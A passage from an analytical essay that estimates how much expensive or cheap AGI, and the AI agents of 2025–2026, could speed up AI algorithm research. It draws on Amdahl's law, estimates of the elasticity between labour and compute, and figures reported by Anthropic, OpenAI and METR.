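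An AGI would suddenly expand the research workforce without running short of talent, since the thousandth copy is as able as the first. But its copies would probably repeat each other's work more than human researchers do. A single copy that thinks ten times as fast has less of this problem because it knows what it has already tried, which is a reason to pay extra for speed if the chips allow it.

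Ideas can also become harder to find as a field advances. Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measured research effort by dividing the main chip companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Density kept growing at about 35% a year, so progress per researcher must have fallen. The size of the fall depends on which spending they count. In an earlier working paper version, progress per researcher fell by a factor of 8 on the most conservative measure and 26 on the broadest.

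If density doubled every two years, the 18-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014 means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If an AGI doubled the whole field's research effort, which then stayed at the new level, and no work was duplicated, the next doubling of density would take one year instead of two, but the sixth would take almost two years again. The first five would take 6.7 years, compared with ten on the historical trend, where effort keeps growing. The field would start out moving twice as fast, but the average speed-up over those five doublings would be 1.5, and it would keep shrinking unless the AGI's contribution kept growing.

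Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that this finding depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count every gain of a given percentage in transistor density as the same amount of ideas. If each idea is instead taken to add a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rises about 64,000-fold in the same data.

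This is a good objection to the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues themselves wrote that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. The objection matters less for estimating a speed-up. Cutting an AGI's price from $2,500 to $25 an hour requires a hundredfold improvement, so a forecaster needs to know how much research each further doubling takes.

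### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

Calculations with Amdahl's law have mostly assumed that the AGI runs the same experiments as people would, with less thinking time between them. The main dispute about the method is whether this is fair. A better researcher might find the flaw in the first robot hand before the workshop builds it. It might also test five variants in one round instead of one after another, or learn more from each test.

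If the AGI avoids one of the two rounds and also thinks ten times as fast, the project takes 5.6 months and the speed-up is 4.3. That is well above the ceiling of 3, which applies only if the eight months of waiting stay fixed. Duraisamy similarly notes that the shares might change once intelligence passes some threshold, which could make the speed-up larger.

The number of experiments a team runs also depends on how long thinking takes. If another month of analysis would save half a round of testing, a team may well skip the analysis and build the prototype. If the same team could think much faster, it would do the analysis first, so some of today's experiments are run only because they are quicker than the analysis that could replace them.

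The reply is that some facts, such as exactly how a rubber fingertip will wear over 100,000 grips, can only be measured. A brilliant researcher may know which test to run and still have to wait for the result. One contributor to the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* concedes that choosing experiments very well can make up for some of the time they take, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold up a complex process.

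The discussion's title refers to the idea that an AI might be strongest where people are slowest. For example, 200 research activities might run at once, of which 199 take people a year each and one takes them a century. An AI that is half as fast as people at some of the 199, but a hundred times as fast at the last, would finish everything in two years. The arithmetic is correct and consistent with Amdahl's law, because the AI can shorten nearly all of the time. The example fails if the century is spent waiting for something to grow or wear out. A critic also pointed out that nobody had named a single activity on which AI research depends so heavily.

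A forecaster can narrow the disagreement by going through a field's past projects and asking why each round of testing was necessary. Some rounds fixed mistakes that a well-informed colleague could have caught, while others measured something that nobody could have known beforehand. The share of rounds that fixed such mistakes roughly indicates how much waiting an AGI could avoid. This estimate may be too low for an AGI far better than any colleague, or too high because mistakes look easier to catch in hindsight.

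If the answer is uncertain, the forecaster should average the months rather than the speed-ups. With an even chance of avoiding the second round, the expected time is 7.6 months, halfway between 9.6 and 5.6. Dividing 24 months by 7.6 gives a speed-up of 3.2, whereas averaging the two speed-ups gives 3.4. The gap grows when the possible outcomes are further apart.

This dispute matters most for an AGI that is too expensive to use as staff. When the AGI merely added to the hours of thinking, spending $1 billion on it at $250,000 an hour saved the project five days. If a few hours of its advice instead spared the team one round, the project would finish four months early. That is a speed-up of only 1.2, but the advice would cost a tiny part of the budget.

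### Signs of a bad estimate

The most common mistake is probably to calculate p from the number of tasks instead of the calendar time they take. If 95 of a project's 100 tasks are intellectual, but the other five take up a third of the calendar, the ceiling is 3. Counting tasks would set p at 0.95 and give a ceiling of 20. Counting hours of work is also misleading, because somebody may spend two hours on an application and then wait three months for the reply.

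Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists similar delays in laboratory science. Legal agreements between universities and permission to use protected genomic data take many months, and finding reviewers for a paper can take as long. Training a scientist to work independently takes years. Blekhman thinks AI currently shortens almost none of these delays. Some of them result from rules that institutions could change, so they are less fixed than the time a fingertip takes to wear out. But a forecaster who assumes these delays will disappear should say who will change the rules.

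Another mistake is to remove one bottleneck and ignore the next. Suppose the robot-hand team needs a special motor that takes six months to arrive. At human speed, this causes no delay, because the team orders the motor on the first day and doesn't need it until the eighth month. With an AGI thinking ten times as fast, the first design is ready in less than a month, and the team then has to wait for the motor. The project takes 14.8 months instead of 9.6, and the speed-up falls from 2.5 to 1.6. This wait doesn't appear in the original schedule, so even a correct measurement of p would miss it. The forecaster has to redraw the schedule with the faster steps and look for new delays.

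The same thing can happen to a whole technology. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in AI progress, in which AI rapidly improves one of two necessary algorithms but not the other. If each accounts for half the computing cost, making the first a thousand times as efficient only about halves the total. Improvements to one part can also reach a limit of their own. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A forecaster who extends the early part of such a spurt in a straight line will greatly overestimate the speed-up.

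## Algorithm research when computing power for experiments is fixed

An AGI without a body could do every step of algorithm research, but its thinking would compete with its experiments for the laboratory's chips.

### Where the research cycle needs chips

Suppose a researcher thinks of a change that might cut the cost of training a language model by 5%. She codes the change and tests it on a small model. If it works, she tests it on a much larger one, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Then she analyses the results and decides whether to use the change in the laboratory's next main model.

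An AGI could finish the thinking, coding and analysis sooner than a person, but the trial runs would still depend on the supply of chips. A small run needs little computing power, so the laboratory is limited mainly by how many it has the chips to run. A large run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. More thinking would not make those chips calculate faster, but the AGI could make a large run unnecessary, catch a bug before the run starts, or detect early that the run has failed.

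The AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed said that with abundant AI labour, a laboratory could monitor every experiment constantly, stop the hopeless ones early and make each one as informative as the best are today. Some expected only a small effect. Overall, they thought that 900 times the labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but they stressed how unsure they were.

Final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% went to scaling experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and other work. Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total computing expenses with its own estimates of what the released models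 cost to train, so the 90% is a remainder, and outsiders don't know how much of it paid for experiments.

If all $4.5 billion had gone to experiments, it would have paid for 900 runs at $5 million each, or 90,000 at $50,000 each. An AGI needs chips that could otherwise be used for those runs. One copy that costs $2,500 an hour occupies 1,000 H100s, each renting for $2.50 an hour.

Laboratories have already begun to make this trade with existing AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. OpenAI presumably thinks those chips are more useful for writing code than for running experiments, but it might not make the same choice with a system that cost a hundred times as much per hour.

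### Two estimates of the elasticity

How much a laboratory loses by giving up experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If the laboratories responded by raising computing power per employee by a larger factor than its relative price fell, the elasticity is above 1.

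The data consist of 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. For pay, they used DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where they could, and otherwise estimated it from job advertisements and salary websites.

Two statistical models gave different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. The first measured computing as the raw amount used for research and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can largely take the place of computing. The second measured it as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest AI models and gave −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra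 experiments.

The results differ because computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while frontier-size experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing. They would do this as computing became cheaper if it could replace labour, but they would also do it as frontier-size experiments became more expensive if they could not do without those experiments.

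Neither estimate is very solid. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the estimate of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89, when they calculated computing prices another way. In practice, 0.89 differs little from 1, since with an even mix of labour and computing it puts the ceiling at about 330 times the present speed. But the case for easy substitution does depend on how computing is priced.

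The frontier-experiments estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that research computing in the same year was about nine times the computing used for final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, its value doesn't matter, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also means that every laboratory could run the same number of frontier-size experiments every year, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

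The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and the method treats all employees as equally able. Even with better records, four companies over a decade are probably too little data to settle the question.

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power matters a great deal if AI labour becomes abundant. Whitfill and Wu show that if it is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. They consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off the same acceleration without AI.

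### Whether better research needs fewer chips

Sceptics of rapid progress often borrow an elasticity from other industries. A figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, with an even mix of inputs, implies that AI algorithms could improve at most about six times as fast as today, however many brilliant researchers a laboratory had. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson says he thinks a ceiling below 10 times today's pace is implausible. He thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times or higher.

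One of his reasons is that the economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. The economic data also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and he calls it heroic to extend them to a thousandfold change. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, something fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

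Davidson also argues that progress depends on the number of experiments, and that algorithms that are twice as efficient let a laboratory run twice as many on the same chips. The sceptic can reply that this holds only for experiments on models of a fixed ability. The largest models use the better algorithms too, so the number of experiments near their size stays the same.

Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the laboratory's chips. He also points out that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, progress should have slowed.

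The historical evidence counts against the view that progress depends only on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder version of the objection, because laboratories were also hiring rapidly and using far more computing power in total.

How much small experiments can help depends on how well they predict large ones, and the evidence here favours the sceptic. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites work in which researchers retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The work accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes whose benefit depends on model size contributed 2,700-fold and everything else only about 2.6-fold. Researchers confined to small models might have missed most of that progress. However, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, researchers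 may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had a reason to look for other kinds.

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite limited chips. By this he means that better algorithms alone make a laboratory's training compute at least 100,000 times as effective within a year.

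His argument is about abundant AI labour, and a high-cost AGI supplies so little of it that the elasticity hardly matters.

### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* builds its comparison on three imaginary companies with the same total computing but different staff and time:

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Quality | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
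| SlowCorp | 800 | none above today's median | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | like today's leading laboratories | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | all world-class | 50 years |

Ryan Greenblatt, the essay's main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He thinks the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. To allow for duplicated work, he gives AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, which has only five times as many as SlowCorp.

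An elasticity below 1 would explain how SlowCorp could be severely slowed while AutomatedCorp gained little. Another possible explanation is that research methods are adapted to today's ratio of people to chips. A company that suddenly lost most of its staff would do much worse than one that had always been short of people and had automated its experiments to compensate. If the adapted SlowCorp is the right comparison, its handicap is smaller, and so is the gain that symmetry implies for AutomatedCorp.

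The essay is a poor guide to a high-cost AGI because AutomatedCorp's AI workers are extremely cheap. Greenblatt assumes that they use 2 million of the company's 10 million H100s and do the work of about 10 million people thinking at normal speed. The equivalent of one person therefore needs a fifth of an H100, which costs 50 cents an hour if a chip rents for $2.50 an hour. If the equivalent of one person cost $2,500 an hour, the same 2 million chips would run 2,000 copies, and at $250,000 an hour they would run 20. Greenblatt notes that the first AI researchers might be fewer and slower, and that his scenario may describe a time after costs have fallen.

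### When progress would sustain itself

Even a small initial speed-up could grow, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI can find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it requires that

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

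The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. At that return, a laboratory that has doubled algorithmic efficiency needs twice the research effort to double it again in the same time.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

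The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, though they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

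The comparison makes the threshold look more certain than it is. In one of the listed estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, which is below the reported gain. But research effort includes experiments as well as engineers' work, so even a true fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort by less than fourfold.

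Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula for the gain in research effort per point of capability. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a factor of 0.15–0.3, which reflects how much a point of capability is worth relative to more copies. Even with a factor of 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach a 15% gain per point. The factor comes from a 2023 study and may be out of date, but the formula suggests that a loop powered by expensive AI would leave much less of a fixed budget for experiments.

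Acceleration could also stall on the parts of the work that AI doesn't improve, as in the growth spurts described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures (the basic designs of models), which take more resources to test. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, in which case faster algorithm research would bring less of the transformation forecasters expect.

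### A capable AI that costs too much

Most of these models represent AI labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing power. A high-cost AGI has nearly complete capability but poor efficiency.

In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory's research output can't exceed its human researchers plus the number of researchers its AI is equivalent to. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that spends $1 billion on an AGI at $2,500 an hour gets the equivalent of 200 more, so its output rises by at most 20%. At the same price, an AI that can do only 200/1,200 of the tasks, or about 17%, would do just as well, because those tasks provide enough work for all the AI labour the laboratory can afford. Further capability adds nothing until the AI becomes cheaper.

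If an AI can do only half of the tasks but costs $25 an hour, the same $1 billion buys the equivalent of 20,000 researchers. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, research output is nearly five times as high as before, because the human researchers can concentrate on the other half. By this measure, a cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities helps algorithm research far more than an expensive one that can do every task.

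Tadepalli also finds that efficiency is the more likely obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration. In this model, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough, meaning that each must have a return above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Estimates of efficiency progress range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

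The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't measure how much a laboratory loses by taking chips away from experiments. It also counts superhuman skill at a task as efficiency, so an AGI that chose experiments far better than any person could count as efficient at that task even at $250,000 an hour.

### A worked range for $5 billion

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and $5 billion of computing a year, about as much as OpenAI had for research in 2024, and uses all of it for experiments. It then moves $1 billion of computing to an AGI that is as good per hour as one of its researchers. Experiments fall to 0.8 times their old level, while labour rises by an amount that depends on the AGI's price. With labour and computing weighted equally in the substitution formula, the speed-ups are:

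| Price per hour | Labour compared with before | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 21 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| $2,500 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| $250,000 | 1.002 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A number below 1 means that research slows down. At $2,500 an hour or more, using the AGI as ordinary staff slows research at every elasticity in the table, because the lost experiments would have contributed more than the added thinking. If the elasticity is zero, as the frontier-experiments estimate suggests, research slows to 0.8 times its old speed even at $25 an hour.

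With equal weights, moving the first few chips to the AGI is worthwhile only if an hour of its work costs less than the computing budget divided by the researchers' total hours. Here, that break-even price is $5 billion divided by 2 million hours, or $2,500 an hour. Equal weights imply that the laboratory would pay far more than today's wages for another good researcher but can't find one. If it could hire as many as it wanted at $150 an hour, the AGI would have to cost less than $150 an hour to justify the chips it uses.

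At $25 an hour, the best division of the chips depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the AGI's best share is about 8%, for a speed-up of 1.7. At an elasticity of 1, it is about half, for a speed-up of 5. At 2.58, the formula gives a best share of more than 99% and a speed-up of about 33 with almost no experiments. That result is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to apply Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate to changes this large.

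The $25 row also assumes that the copies never duplicate each other's work. With the pessimistic exponent of 0.4 used earlier as an illustration, the row's three figures fall to 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9.

A laboratory could get more out of an expensive AGI by asking it only which experiments to run. At $250,000 an hour, 400 hours of advice would cost $100 million, or 2% of the computing budget, and would be worth buying if it made the remaining experiments slightly more than 2% more informative. If the advice doubled what the laboratory learned from each experiment, the speed-up would be 1.3 to 1.4 across the elasticities in the table. Nobody has shown that a doubling is possible, and some of the researchers in Forethought's interviews would probably doubt it. A reasonable range for the speed-up on this budget is therefore 1 to 1.4 with an AGI that costs $250,000 an hour and is used sparingly, and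 roughly 1.3 to 5 with one that costs $25 an hour, unless progress depends on frontier-size experiments alone.

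## What AI systems have so far added to algorithm research

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 can't do all of a researcher's work, but AI companies already rely on them heavily in their own research. Reported benefits range from a 52-fold gain on one programming task to overall progress about 17% faster. Much of that difference comes from the companies measuring different things.

### Tasks with an automatic score

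AI has made its largest gains on tasks that a computer can score, because the system can try something, measure the result and try again without waiting for a person. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible, while ensuring the code still passes fixed checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

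Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. In METR's NanoGPT speedrun, where human contestants had already set a series of records, the best agent gained only about 1.5%. A laboratory's main training code is probably more like the speedrun's, since skilled engineers have already worked hard on it.

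A more practical example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind reported in 2025. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve made one kernel (a small, heavily used routine that runs on the chip) 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The kernel had therefore taken up only about 5% of the training time, assuming "23% faster" means 1.23 times its old speed. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. Both gains are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but neither makes research much faster.

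In April 2026 Anthropic published a longer project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, a week of work by two people would cost about $12,000 before computing, so the agents cost perhaps 50% more and closed four times as much of the gap.

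The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is what a sceptic of small experiments would expect.

### Whole research tasks

Most research has no automatic score, and AI does less well at it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a success rate. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks from OpenAI's researchers that an AI classifier judged successful.

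In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update gave estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

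The agents' October success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than the rule of thumb in *Agent economics* predicts. Under that rule, a 46% success rate at one length becomes about 21% at twice the length, but the agents achieved 35%. Their failures may depend more on the kind of work than on how long it takes, which would make long tasks less expensive than the rule implies. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may raise the success rate on long tasks by keeping the hardest ones for themselves. OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

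In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reads the same data much more pessimistically. He estimates that the success rate drops below 80% once tasks are longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

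Both readings are consistent with the data. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can be very useful to a researcher who checks everything anyway, but a laboratory that wants to run agents unsupervised needs much higher reliability. By that standard, the agents can't be trusted with more than short tasks.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy. These figures come from Anthropic's index, which draws on internal records such as Slack messages and uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

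The 26% of work that Claude leads is only a rough guide to how much faster research has become. If that work had taken 26% of the time and now took none, and everything else went on at the old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller, because people still have to set up and check the work that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also speeds up some of the remaining 74%.

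In July 2026, researchers outside the AI companies tested agents on complete projects. They gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to judge the resulting write-ups. The authors rejected both. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what was good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design and failed to back out of dead ends. They also drifted from their instructions and managed their resources poorly, which is a serious fault on a fixed budget. A second model failed in the same ways. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures were in judgement, which automatic scores mostly don't test.

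Anthropic has tried to measure models' judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of moment it is, so the 64% figure is little help in deciding whether to follow the model's advice.

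OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes interviews about GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Researchers who worked on the main stage of training attributed every core idea in GPT-6 Astra to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights.

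### More code and more experiments

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would presumably never have paid someone to do them, so they were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

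Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined whether eight times the code means eight times the research. Suppose that every research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time on the other work, even instant coding could only double their code output. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken up at least seven-eighths of their time. They probably write more code for each result now, in which case research output has risen much less than eightfold.

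Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them vary a lot. Technical staff surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was about four times the output they would have without AI. By October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times the level without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure came partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

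OpenAI asked a better question, which was what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. In the substitution formula, with equal weights and an elasticity of 1, that raises research output by a factor of 1.3. The answer about computing power implies a factor of 1.2. These trades were hypothetical, but the factors they imply are far below 12.

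The agents are also expensive. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from about $1,500 in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, twice the cost of a junior researcher at METR's wage. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, but the chips running the agents could have run experiments instead. Its researchers seem to think the agents are worth having. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a 2024 model and the help of a mid-career engineer.

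OpenAI's researchers have also been running more experiments, with the number per active experimenter reaching a record in August 2026. But the company's stock of chips had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be credited to AI alone. That same month, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips in use for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which suggests that the supply of chips was still limiting their work.

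### The overall pace of progress

A forecast depends on how much faster the models themselves improve. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On 5 November, METR published a higher estimate after reviewing Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and conducting about 15 interviews with staff.

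METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this estimate depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had estimated about 1.7 without the newest of them.

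METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which carries a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for around 80% of this acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times as fast. The speed-up from AI is therefore 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6.

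These numbers warrant caution because the index covers easily checked tasks, on which AI companies can make the fastest progress, and METR thinks growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. In his reply, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

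OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and the indices may differ. But OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if AI alone doubled the pace, OpenAI's figure would probably be higher.

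Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which leaves other inputs, such as staff and the chips that run experiments and agents.

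None of these companies had a fixed budget, and a laboratory whose spending had stayed level would probably have gained less than Anthropic did. However, METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experimental compute, data or ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review and that it wasn't confident in its current view.

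Researchers also disagree about how close current gains are to a self-sustaining loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain the loop, a much larger gap than the one between 9% and 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. He wrote this in September, before METR published its findings.

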